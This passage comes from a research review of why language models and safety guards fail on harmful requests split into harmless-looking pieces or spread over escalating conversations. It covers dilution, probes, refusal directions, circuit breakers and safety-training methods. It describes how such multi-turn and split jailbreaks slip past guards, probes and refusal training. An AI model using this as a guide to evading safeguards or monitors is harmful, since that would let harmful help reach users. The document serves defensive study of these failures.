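The pieces may well score lower, since none of them states the goal. Without filler, that hardly matters, because the pieces make up most of the input. In an invented input with 150 tokens of pieces and a 20-token instruction, the pieces get 150/170, or 88%, of the attention even with no score advantage (*g* = 0). In Fu and colleagues' tests, the safety ratio was already 40 points or more lower for split requests without filler. Dilution can't explain that drop, however much of it comes from splitting rather than from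 the difference in content.

A second problem for the explanation is that safety ratios on explicit requests stayed high in long inputs. An explicit request is a single sentence, so 64,000 tokens of filler should dilute it at least as much as it dilutes several longer pieces, but the average safety ratio at that length was still 95%. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio fell from 100% to 55%, which accounts for more than half of the average decline, while the other 14 models all stayed at 91% or higher. Some of those high scores may come from models that overlooked the request.

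A guard that misses a harmful passage lets it through, but a model answering users cannot fulfil a request it misses. Dilution can therefore produce harmful help only if the answering model attends to the pieces enough to use them but too little to refuse. This could in principle happen if refusal is determined as the answer begins, when attention is spread thinly, and the model then concentrates on one piece after another as it writes. The studies of split requests described so far did not measure attention at those two moments.

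The effect of extra reasoning is also evidence against severe dilution. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that when many filler tokens get attention scores nearly as high as the relevant tokens, generating more tokens doesn't help unless one of the new tokens first gives the relevant ones substantial attention. In Fu and colleagues' tests, more reasoning made GPT-oss-120b much safer on split requests even at 64,000 tokens, so the model could evidently still attend to the pieces.

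Several other results don't fit the simple formula:

- Moving the pieces apart made GPT-oss-120b less safe even when the total length stayed the same, and the formula has no term for distance.
- Filler on the same topic as the request should compete harder for attention, but it made models safer. It also raised the guards' recall in *LongGuard*, by 2 to 4 points. Chen, Wu and Hu had screened their filler for harm, so warning signs in the filler are an unlikely cause of that smaller gain.
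- Padding an explicit task should only ever lower refusal. When Hadeliya and colleagues did this, refusal fell in one model but rose in another. It stayed very high in GPT-5, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 it dipped slightly and then jumped near the model's maximum input length.

### Why checking chunks fails on split requests

Chunked detection works because a harmful passage still looks harmful when the guard reads it by itself, but the separate pieces of a split request may not. Suppose a guard reads a 32,000-word input in 64 chunks of 500 words, and four pieces of a request lie at random positions in it. All four fall in the same chunk about once in 260,000 inputs (1/64³), and in 91% of inputs no chunk contains more than one piece.

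The guard would then have to judge each piece alone. It might still catch some split requests, since single pieces can contain warning signs, but it would miss a request whose pieces are all neutral. *LongGuard* did not test chunking on split requests, so this is a prediction.

Results from agent tasks support it. The guards in *Hidden in Plain Sight* rarely flagged a subtask seen alone. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guards on increasing numbers of steps from a task. None flagged more than 5% of first steps alone. Llama Guard 3's rate rose from 4% with one step to 12% with two and 22% with three, although some of that rise may come from later steps that look suspicious by themselves. With all the steps joined, it still flagged only 27% of tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt when a classifier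 read outputs together with the conversation than when separate classifiers checked inputs and outputs.

Sharpening could also backfire on split requests, because it widens the differences between the pieces. If one piece scores 1 point higher than another, each of its tokens gets 2.7 times as much attention. Halving the temperature raises that to 7.4 times. A model that has to combine the pieces might then give too little attention to the lower-scoring one.

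### How much of the drop can dilution explain?

Comparing the safety ratio on split requests with and without filler gives an upper limit on the effect of dilution. The third column below shows the points lost between explicit and split requests without filler, and the fourth shows the further loss when Fu and colleagues placed the pieces in 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Safety ratio on split requests, no filler → 64,000 tokens | Lost before any filler | Lost with filler |
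|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% → 40% | 9 points | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% → 52% | 19 points | 29 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% → 16% | 76 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% → 60% | 56 points | none (gained 16) |
| Average of 15 models | 56% → 42% | 44 points | 14 points |

On average, filler accounts for 14 of the 58 points lost. Dilution probably accounts for less than that, because filler also adds length and separates the pieces. In the guard tests, about two thirds of the loss disappeared when the harmful passage was repeated instead of surrounded by filler. If the same proportion held for split requests, dilution would explain about 9 of the 58 points. This estimate is very rough because it applies a result from guards checking intact passages to models answering split requests.

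The models also vary widely around the average. Filler lowered the ratio in 12 of the 15 models, and in GPT-oss-120b it accounts for most of the drop. Dilution could be a major cause in that model, even though it explains little about GPT-4.1. GPT-oss-120b's weights are public, so researchers could check by measuring its attention to the pieces as more filler is added, as Chen, Wu and Hu did with guards.

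## Is the harmful goal represented too weakly inside the model?

GPT-4.1 gave full harmful help with about three quarters of split requests even when there was no filler to draw attention away from them. A second explanation is that each piece produces a signal of harm in the model's activations that is too weak to trigger a refusal. Researchers have found that such signals weaken in conversations that escalate gradually, but they measured only one small model and a modified version of it. Other studies suggest that a model can represent harm internally and still comply.

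### The refusal direction

In Llama 3 8B, each layer produces 4,096 activations at every position in a text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open chat models. They recorded the activations at the fixed tokens that follow the user's text and subtracted one average from the other:

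*r* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

This gives a candidate direction for every layer and position, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate requests. The reading for a new activation *x* is its length along that direction:

reading = (*x* · *r*) / |*r*|

If activations had only two numbers and *r* were (3, 4), an activation of (6, 8) would have a reading of (18 + 32)/5 = 10, and one of (4, −3) would have a reading of 0.

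When Arditi and colleagues erased this component from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The direction therefore helps to cause refusal.

Researchers derived this measure entirely from explicit requests, however, and still compute it that way. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones, each sent as a single message. A low reading on a split request could mean that the model doesn't represent it as harmful, or only that the request differs from the examples used to compute the measure.

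Researchers also train probes, which learn from labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way to find out what information a model holds internally, and developers have since adapted them for safety monitoring.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could refuse because it represents the request as harmful, or for some other reason, and the refusal direction doesn't distinguish the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the model's answer, a few formatting tokens later.

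When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the answer they resembled those for accepted, harmless ones. The model seemed to detect the harm but lose that information before deciding whether to refuse.

The later position might instead reflect a mistaken judgement by the model that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering models, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations as the model runs. During steering, they asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though it makes a model refuse the request itself. The researchers also found that harm directions vary between types of risk, while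 refusal directions are more uniform. A measurement of harm based on one type of request may therefore miss harm in another.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the comparison on 15 models and confirmed that the two positions carry different signals. The reading just before the answer closely tracked whether each model refused, but the reading at the end of the request had little to do with it.

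They then tested the readings on 2,248 existing requests that had been reworded without changing their purpose. To compare detectors fairly, they set each one to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused.

| Detector | Harmful reworded requests caught |
|---|---|
| Harm reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier that only counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
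| Reading just before the answer | 44% |

On the reworded requests, the harm reading did no better than counting words. It ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one only 62% of the time, compared with at least 99.8% on ordinary explicit requests. Much of what it detects may therefore be alarming wording. Split requests contain less of that wording than explicit ones, so the reading would probably do even worse on them, although Mishra and colleagues did not test this.

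The 44% in the last row also calls for caution because Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were refusals in different words or partial, cleaned-up answers, so the reading was partly detecting refusals that the phrase matching had missed.

### A toy model of weak evidence

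Suppose a request carries *S* = 6 units of evidence of harm, split equally among its pieces, and the model refuses when any piece carries more than 2.5 units.

| Pieces | Evidence in each piece | Does any piece exceed 2.5? | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | yes | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | no | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | no | 6 |

Refusal drops sharply between two pieces and three. A model that added up the pieces would get 6 units however many pieces there were, and would always refuse.

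Refusal of a single request stops abruptly as the number of pieces grows, but a benchmark averages over many requests, so its refusal rate falls gradually. The model refuses a request of strength *S*, split into *n* equal pieces, when *S* is greater than 2.5*n*. If strengths are spread evenly between 2.5 and 12.5, the model refuses all the requests when each is given in one piece, 75% when each is split into two, 50% with three pieces and 25% with four.

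The averages that Fu and colleagues measured without filler follow a different pattern. Their safety ratio was 100% for explicit requests, then 60%, 54% and 52%. If the pieces were equal, these figures would require 40% of requests to have strengths between 2.5 and 5, only 8% between 5 and 10, and 52% above 10. It would be odd for a collection of similar requests to have so few in the middle range.

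Two more realistic changes would give an early drop and then a plateau:

- The pieces may be unequal. If the evidence divides as 4, 1 and 1, the first piece triggers a refusal by itself. Only about half of the splits in that benchmark had a warning sign, whatever the number of pieces, so refusals triggered by those signs would drop at the first split and then stay level.
- The models may have different thresholds. With *S* = 6, a model with a threshold of 4 refuses only the explicit request, while one with a threshold of 1 still refuses at five pieces. An average over both kinds drops at the first split and then stays level until the sixth. GPT-oss-120b, which was safe on most splits, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely was, fit this pattern.

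Many versions of the toy model can match the curve, so the match is weak evidence for any one of them. The explicit requests also differed from the split requests in content, which could explain part of the first drop even if there is no threshold.

Adding up all the evidence can also make the model refuse harmless text. If every harmless sentence carries 0.05 units by chance, a text of 60 such sentences reaches 3 and is refused. Averaging the few highest scores is a compromise. Suppose a harmless text with one alarming technical term has three passages that score 3, 0 and 0, and a split request has three pieces that score 2, 2 and 2. Any threshold on the highest score that catches the split request also catches the harmless text. The averages are 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 on the average separates them.

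He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes that average the scores of the eight most suspicious 16-token stretches. Earlier probes tended to raise false alarms over single technical terms in harmless conversations about biology. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the new probes caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes did.

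That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the probes can combine separate pieces. The stretches overlap, so all eight can fit in a single passage of 23 tokens. A probe for split requests would have to take its highest scores from different parts of the input.

### Conversations that escalate gradually

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, measured how a signal of harm changes with conversation length. They studied five conversations in which a user led Llama 3 8B from harmless questions to harmful help. In each, they kept the model's final answer fixed and varied how many of the latest turns the model read with it. A probe labelled every token of that answer as harmful or harmless.

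The probe tended to label fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful as the model was given more turns to read. The number usually dropped most when the model could read the second-to-last turn as well as the last one. When it could read the whole conversation, the answers looked more like harmless text than harmful text.

The toy model can't produce this result, because adding text can't lower the highest score in an input, or the total if no piece scores below zero. In these conversations, the same words scored differently depending on what came before them. A more realistic model would have to let the evidence in each piece depend on its context.

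Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the history in three ways:

- They pasted the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The readings were nearly identical, and the model generally still gave the harmful answer. So the format of separate turns made little difference, at least in these five cases.
- They hid the model's earlier replies. More of the final answer then registered as harmful in some conversations, but in others little changed.
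- They replaced the history with an explicit request for the same thing. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose consistently.

The probe is a weak point. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained it on single requests and their answers, 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless, and it labelled 99.7% of test tokens correctly. However, they appear to have split the data by token, so parts of the same answer could be in both the training and test sets. The training data also included no long conversations, and any history, even an innocent one, might shift an answer's representation away from those of the harmful examples. They accept that the probe may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. Testing it on harmful answers placed after unrelated harmless conversations would be a useful control.

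The model had also given harmful help in all five conversations. Without similar conversations that ended in refusal, it is hard to tell whether the low readings are related to its compliance.

### Why a defence built on these signals misses them

Circuit breakers are a defence that works directly on activations. Developers fine-tune a model so that its activations for harmful exchanges no longer point the same way as they did in the original model, which stops it from writing a coherent harmful answer. The training penalty is

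penalty = max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations)

It reaches zero when the two are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the activations for harmless exchanges unchanged.

The training examples are single requests with their answers. In the protected version of Llama 3 8B, the internal representations of the final answers in escalating conversations mostly lay among those of the harmless examples. Training had taught the model to leave the harmless representations unchanged, so the defence was unlikely to act on these final answers.

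Automated escalating conversations succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the protected one, so the defence lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Earlier work had found that single-turn attacks of kinds absent from the defence's training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. The 54.2% and 3.8% figures aren't fully comparable, because each automated conversation could run for ten turns and step back to try again up to ten times. The 10-point difference is a better measure of the defence's effect, since both models faced the same procedure.

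### The refusal signal turn by turn

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the refusal direction itself, also in Llama 3 8B. These readings are from the model's final layer.

| Input | Reading along the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Original explicit request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.008 |

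Li and colleagues argue that each compliant reply moves the model further from refusal. The order of the measurements fits this claim, but about 94% of the drop comes at the first turn, before the model has replied. That turn also uses softer wording and a different setting for the request, so most of the measured change is an effect of those differences. The later turns add a small decline.

The behavioural tests give better evidence that the conversation history matters. Shuffling the earlier turns while keeping the last question the same made the model comply much less often. A model that only added up evidence of harm would give the same result in any order.

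A reading near zero is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing over several turns have low readings too. The measurement shows that the model isn't about to refuse, which is already clear from its compliance, but not whether the model had noticed the harm.

### Harm unnoticed, or noticed and ignored

Weak representation can mean either that the model never represents the combined goal as harmful, or that it does but the signal doesn't lead to a refusal.

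*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a study of versions of Llama 3 8B that skip some of its 32 layers to save computation, gives an example of the second failure. A probe at layer 16 ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a danger signal at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

They also tested whether later layers determine the outcome by switching one layer on or off while the model read the prompt. In six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful help, and in one case restoring a layer turned harmful help into a refusal. Another 170 responses remained refusals despite the change. The later layers therefore help turn recognition into refusal, although a single layer seldom determines the outcome.

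The figure of 62 in 200 probably overstates how often this happens in intact models. On one set of prompts, a version that skips layers gave harmful answers 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the full model, so skipping layers may itself make the model less likely to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful. Li and Harris don't report how many harmless prompts also produced a danger signal at layer 20. Every prompt also contained the whole request, so the model didn't have to combine separate pieces.

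Other results suggest that both failures occur. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) examined 508 cases in which a model's written reasoning looked safe but its answer was harmful. A probe set to flag 5% of safe answers detected 38% of these cases. In the detected cases, the activations apparently held a sign of harm that the written reasoning did not. In the other 62%, the activations may have held no such sign, or the probe may have missed it.

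*HARC* (2026) reports that attacks work by suppressing the harm and refusal directions before the answer begins, and proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together. GPT-oss-20b's reasoning on split requests contained both kinds of failure. The video models in *V-DEAL* could identify harmful intent but often failed to act on it.

### What each version predicts

The two failures predict different results for split requests, provided that researchers compare them with harmless requests split in the same way.

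| Measurement or change | If the harm is never registered | If it is registered without refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reading at the end of the request | as low as for harmless splits | higher than for harmless splits |
| Refusal reading just before the answer | low | low |
| Multiplying the harm signal already present | little effect | more refusals, mainly of harmful splits |
| Adding a fixed amount along the refusal direction | more refusals of harmful and harmless splits alike | more refusals of harmful and harmless splits alike |

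The refusal reading is low in both cases, so the turn-by-turn measurements can't distinguish them. Adding to the refusal direction doesn't distinguish them either, because it makes a model refuse any request.

Multiplying the harm signal is a sharper test. Suppose the model refuses once the harm reading reaches 2.5, and harmful splits have a reading of 2 while harmless ones have 0.2. Tripling the signal gives 6 and 0.6, so the model refuses only the harmful splits. If the harmful splits also start at 0.2, tripling raises both kinds to only 0.6, and the model still refuses neither. Tripling would also have no effect if a stronger harm signal no longer led to refusal at all, so we would need the original harm reading to tell whether the signal was too weak or its link to refusal had failed.

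### The missing tests on split requests

Few probe studies use requests that are actually split. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, come close with a probe for conversations that try to extract private information from an agent. After each turn they measure how far the activations have moved along a learned direction *w*, and they add up the moves. The intermediate terms cancel:

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) · *w* + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) · *w* + … + (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁) · *w* = (*a*ₜ − *a*₀) · *w*

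where *a*ₜ is the activation after turn *t*. The total depends only on where the activations began and where they are now. If evidence accumulates over the conversation, the model has therefore done the accumulating, and the probe just reads the result.

The probe missed none of the test conversations that sought private information. Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of them and also flagged every harmless conversation, so it is a poor baseline. The test set was small, with at most 40 conversations seeking private information, and whether a request breaches privacy depends on who is asking in a way that the harm in most other requests doesn't.

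Das and Fioretto also trained and tested their probe on Fractured SORRY-Bench, which breaks harmful requests into harmless-looking questions over several turns. Success would show that the activations contain enough information to recognise a split request, but not that the model represents the request as harmful, because a probe trained on split requests can learn other signs, such as an unusual sequence of questions. Researchers would also need a probe trained only on explicit requests and then applied to split ones. This would better test whether the model treats the two alike, though a low score could still come from the unfamiliar format.

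Researchers would also need to choose where to read the activations. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, every input ends with the same neutral instruction, so a reading at the last tokens would detect harm only if the signal had carried over from pieces that may be thousands of tokens earlier. A reasoning model might not join the pieces until it starts to write. Reading the activations after each piece, at the end of the input and at the end of the reasoning would show whether and when a harm signal appears.

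The most informative experiment would present the same harmful material whole and in two, three and four pieces, and divide harmless material the same way. If refusals fell while the model's internal harm signal stayed level, the problem would be in how recognizing harm leads to refusal. If both fell, that would fit the idea that splitting makes the harm harder for the model to detect, and strengthening the harm signal should then restore some of the refusals.

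## Does safety training leave split requests uncovered?

Refusal may also weaken because the examples used to teach it don't resemble split requests. If most of those examples are short requests that state the harm outright, a model may learn to refuse little else. In that case, adding split requests to the training examples should restore refusal, and training without them should not. The experiments support the first prediction better than the second.

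### What published training sets contain

Most published safety sets consist of single requests. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists every example in SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, two sets with images, as a single turn. Those two sets have about 131,000 examples between them. Safety sets for supervised fine-tuning typically hold between 20,000 and more than 300,000 examples, according to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). *LongSafety* (2024) classes two older text sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, as short-context data. Beyond safety, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) found that open recipes for training chat models also rely mainly on single turns.

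Some safety datasets do contain multi-turn conversations, and some of these are old. *Defensive M2S* (2026) built a training set of 779 conversations, each with at least eight user turns, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF red-team conversations and one other attack set. SafeMTData pairs harmful multi-turn queries with refusals, and *X-Boundary* (2025) describes mixing it with twice as much ordinary instruction data. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) adds 11,270 dialogues with several images each. These sets cover conversations but not requests whose pieces are scattered through a long document.

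OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't tell what share of it consists of dialogues, long documents or split requests. This means they can't directly test the explanation on the models people use most. The evidence comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves.

### Training on whole dialogues

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images. They took single questions from existing datasets and had a language model expand each into a dialogue of one to ten turns. Some dialogues were harmless, some disguised a risk and some were strong attacks. A second model then rewrote the user's messages so that they escalated, and a third answered them. Hu and colleagues kept a dialogue only if every answer was safe and the answers were helpful on average,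 which left 12,934 dialogues.

Reinforcement learning followed, on another 2,000 dialogues. Here a tutor model scored each answer and wrote the next user message in response to it, so the attack adapted to the model's weaknesses. The reward for a whole dialogue was

reward = *λ* × lowest score + (1 − *λ*) × average score

Suppose nine answers score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.9, so the failure is fairly easy to miss, but with *λ* = 0.5 the reward drops to 0.45.

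The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model passed a safety threshold after different kinds of training. The first three methods used only single questions.

| Extra safety training | Single questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 25% |
| TIS | 83% | 37% |
| SPA-VL | 77% | 37% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74% | 55% |
| Dialogues, fine-tuning only | 84% | 50% |
| Dialogues, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 88% | 65% |

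Training on dialogues gave the best results in both columns, so it also helped with single questions. But SaFeR-VLM, which was not trained on dialogues, beat fine-tuning on dialogues by 5 points in the second column, though it trailed by 9 points with the smaller model. The training method evidently matters as well as the number of turns in the examples.

A more controlled comparison used the smaller model and changed only the training data. Before training, the model passed 13% of the test dialogues. Fine-tuning raised that to 22% with single questions and 42% with dialogues. Reinforcement learning then lowered the single-question version to 17% and raised the dialogue version to 56%. This is the best evidence that the lack of dialogues in safety training is part of the problem. But the comparison may overstate the effect of adding them. Each training dialogue has about six answers, so if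 the two training sets had the same number of examples, the dialogue version got roughly six times as many answers. The test dialogues also came from much the same process as the training dialogues.

The drop from single questions to dialogues is harder to interpret, because the two columns use different pass marks. The judge gives each answer a safety score from −3 to 3, where 3 is an ideal answer and 2 a correct refusal that lectures the user. A single question passes only with a 3. A dialogue passes if its answers average at least 2.8. Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of scoring 3 and otherwise scores 2. The model passes on 80% of single questions, but a six-turn dialogue can contain at most one lecture, and the chance of that is

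0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 = 66%

So the pass rate can fall by 14 points even if the model never says anything harmful and gets no worse as the dialogue goes on. A drop that size is too small to explain TIS's fall from 83% to 37%, but it means a dialogue can fail without containing any harmful help. Hu and colleagues add that longer dialogues also carried stronger attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns.

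### When the failures come

At each turn, Hu and colleagues measured what share of the dialogues that had been safe so far failed next. Multiplying the shares that survived gives the chance of reaching a given turn without a failure. When only answers with a negative score counted as failures, 9% of dialogues stayed safe for ten turns before training and 80% did afterwards. If the risk were the same at every turn, it would be about 21% per turn before training and about 2% after. The chance of staying safe falls with length even at a constant risk, so these totals can't show whether later turns are more dangerous.

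Hu and colleagues conclude that training pushes failures to later turns. Their other measures suggest that it also changes what happens after a failure. In the smaller model, the share of dialogues with at least one unsafe answer fell from 82% to 32%, while the share that failed at the final turn fell from 56% to 3%, so most of the dialogues that still failed did so only before the final turn. The model may refuse at the end partly because the last question often makes the goal plainest, but for a split request, a refusal that late would do little good.

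A test on SafeMT, the dialogue benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, checks the coverage explanation without relying on Hu and colleagues' own test dialogues. It measures the smaller model's harmful compliance rate at four dialogue lengths.

| Dialogue length | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
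| 8 turns | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

Training improved refusal most in two-turn dialogues, even though it included few that short. Only 4% of the fine-tuning dialogues had one or two turns, and nearly half had seven or more. None of the reinforcement learning dialogues were that short, and three quarters had seven or more turns. If refusal depended mainly on having seen dialogues of the right length, training should have helped most at eight turns. Two-turn dialogues may be closer to explicit requests and so easier to learn from. If so, something other than the number of turns in the training set is limiting refusal in long dialogues.

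Helpfulness does not appear to have declined. The share of dialogues that passed the helpfulness threshold rose from 27% to 70% in the smaller model and from 46% to 72% in the larger one. However, the judge was instructed not to mark down a correct refusal as unhelpful, so a model that politely refuses harmful requests gains on both scales. Hu and colleagues report no separate test of over-refusal, and a model that had become overly cautious in every long conversation could still score well.

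### Four hundred single requests

Safety training may not need to include dialogues to protect a model in conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained five open models on just 400 harmful requests, each paired with a good refusal and a bad answer, with no dialogues among the examples. They tested the models with seven kinds of multi-turn attack, some of which spread the goal over several harmless-looking questions. The attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average across models and attack types, compared with 52% when each model was trained with its best competing method on the same 400 requests.

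What is new is how the model learns from each example. Li and colleagues compare the original model with a copy from which the refusal direction has been erased. For token *j* of the good refusal, they calculate

*r*ⱼ = log(probability in the original) − log(probability in the copy)

A high value marks a token that depends on the model's refusal mechanism. They then add a share of the values that follow:

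*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *λG*ⱼ₊₁

with *λ* = 0.5. If the first token has a value of 2, the second 3 and the rest 0, their totals are 3.5 and 3. The first token now counts for more in training, even though the second has the higher value by itself. Training also makes parts of the bad answer less likely, and a penalty discourages large changes to the model, to protect its other skills.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of safe XSTest prompts each version refused. All the trained versions learned from the same 400 harmful requests.

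| Training | Success of multi-turn attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60% | 11% |
| DPO, a standard preference method | 59% | 10% |
| W-DOOR, which also weights tokens | 59% | 12% |
| TRACE, weakest penalty | 31% | 12% |
| TRACE, default penalty | 27% | 17% |
| TRACE, strongest penalty | 24% | 48% |

Training coverage is the same in every row but the first, yet attack success ranges from 24% to 60%. What a model learns from its examples therefore matters a good deal, as well as which examples it gets. With the weakest penalty, the new method refused about as many safe prompts as W-DOOR but roughly halved attack success, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. Moving from the weakest penalty to the strongest lowered attack success by 8 points but raised over-refusal by 35.

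These results are only limited evidence that safety training doesn't need dialogues. The study includes no competing method trained on dialogues. Even X-Boundary, which has its own multi-turn data, was trained here on the 400 single requests, so we can't tell whether dialogues would have worked better. The models also remain vulnerable, with one automated attack still succeeding 54% of the time on average and 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. Li and colleagues chose their settings for Llama 3.1 8B using the same benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate that model's results.

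The tables also seem to contain errors. The untrained Qwen-3.5-27B has the same seven attack rates as the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, to two decimal places, and W-DOOR's results on Qwen-3.6-27B match its Llama results in six of the seven columns. These matches are very unlikely to be chance. The new method's figures don't repeat in this way, but the comparisons for the two largest models need checking.

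### Why single requests might be enough

Li and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why training on single requests can carry over to dialogues. It concerns *Q*, the probability that the next token is unsafe, given the dialogue or request and the answer so far. Take a point in a dialogue and a matching point in a training example with the same harmful intent. The argument assumes that, for some factor *k*,

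*Q* after training, in the dialogue ≤ *k* × *Q* after training, in the example

*Q* before training, in the example ≤ *k* × *Q* before training, in the dialogue

If training divides *Q* by *s* in the example, it follows that

*Q* after training, in the dialogue ≤ (*k*²/*s*) × *Q* before training, in the dialogue

Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 100 times less likely in the example. If *k* = 5, they are guaranteed to be at least four times less likely in the dialogue (25/100). If *k* = 10, no reduction is guaranteed (100/100).

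The guarantee also covers only the parts of a dialogue that have a matching example. If those account for a share *ρ* of the total risk, and risk doesn't rise elsewhere, the remaining risk is at most

1 − *ρ*(1 − *k*²/*s*)

of what it was. With *ρ* = 0.6 and the fourfold reduction above, that is 55%. Even perfect suppression would leave 40%. This total adds up token probabilities over the dialogues that the trained model ends up in, which aren't the ones the original model would have had, so a lower total doesn't strictly prove that the trained model is safer than the original.

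The argument depends mainly on the first inequality, under which the trained model is at most *k* times as likely to go wrong in a dialogue as in a matching single request. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether that bound holds. Li and colleagues point out that researchers could check it directly, but they don't estimate *k* or *ρ*.

Their attack results allow a rough check. In Gemma-3-1B, training lowered the success rate of one single-turn attack from 18% to 0.1%, a factor of 180. The average success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 62% to 27%, a factor of 2.3. Part of that difference arises because a conversation counts as a failure if any answer in it is harmful. With six independent turns, a 15% risk per turn gives 62%, and a 5% risk gives 26%, so the observed fall would correspond to a threefold reduction per turn, still far below 180.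 Success rates aren't token probabilities, and the attacks differ in strength, so these results can't give a value for *k*. But they suggest that most of the suppression seen with single requests did not carry over to dialogues.

This argument is about making harmful tokens less likely, but that may also have little to do with the method's success. When Li and colleagues removed the part of training that suppresses the harmful answer in Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate rose only from 27% to 35%. When they instead removed the new weighting of the refusal, it rose to 50%. Strengthening the start of a refusal, which the argument doesn't cover, seems to have helped more than suppressing harmful answers.

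The argument is also harder to apply to split requests, because it matches contexts by intent and the intent of a split request emerges only once the model has several pieces. An early turn may have no harmful intent to match. Earlier results show that the form of a request affects refusal even when its intent stays the same. For example, refusal changed when Fu and colleagues moved the pieces apart.

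### A warning token that survives a longer chat

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, also trained on single turns and tested on longer input. They taught three small models to produce a special warning token whenever they gave harmful content. The service running the model can watch for this token, which the user never sees, and block the answer. Training changes the rest of the answer as little as possible.

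The longer test used 50 ordinary chats, each with a harmful request added at the end. The probability of the warning token did not decline as the chats grew to about 2,000 tokens. A model that learns to recognise harm from single turns can therefore still recognise it after several harmless ones.

However, those harmful requests were all explicit and unrelated to the earlier turns. The test therefore measures how length affects flagging, rather than how splitting affects refusal, and its 2,000 tokens are few compared with the 64,000 in Fu and colleagues' benchmark. The method could in principle work on split requests, because the model can raise the flag at any point in its answer, including after it has joined the pieces, whereas a refusal usually has to come at the start. Nobody appears to have tested the method on split requests.

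Xhonneux and colleagues checked for false alarms on 159 harmless prompts, 40 of which were worded similarly to the harmful ones. They report almost no loss of performance on harmless tasks. They didn't test harmless dialogues that gradually approach a sensitive subject, although a model that checks for an emerging goal would be most likely to raise false alarms on these.

### Ordinary skills also suffer

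Models may refuse less in conversations simply because they do everything a little worse there. Graf and colleagues tested this for ordinary chat. They put up to seven related questions and answers before a question, then had a judge compare the model's answer with its answer to the same question alone. Each question made sense by itself, so the model never needed to remember the earlier ones. A score of 50% means the two answers were equally good.

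Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5 Chat (40%), GPT-5.2 (48%) and Olmo 3 7B (39%), an open model whose training data is public. Only Qwen 3 8B did better with the earlier turns, at 53%. The drop in conversation is therefore not limited to safety.

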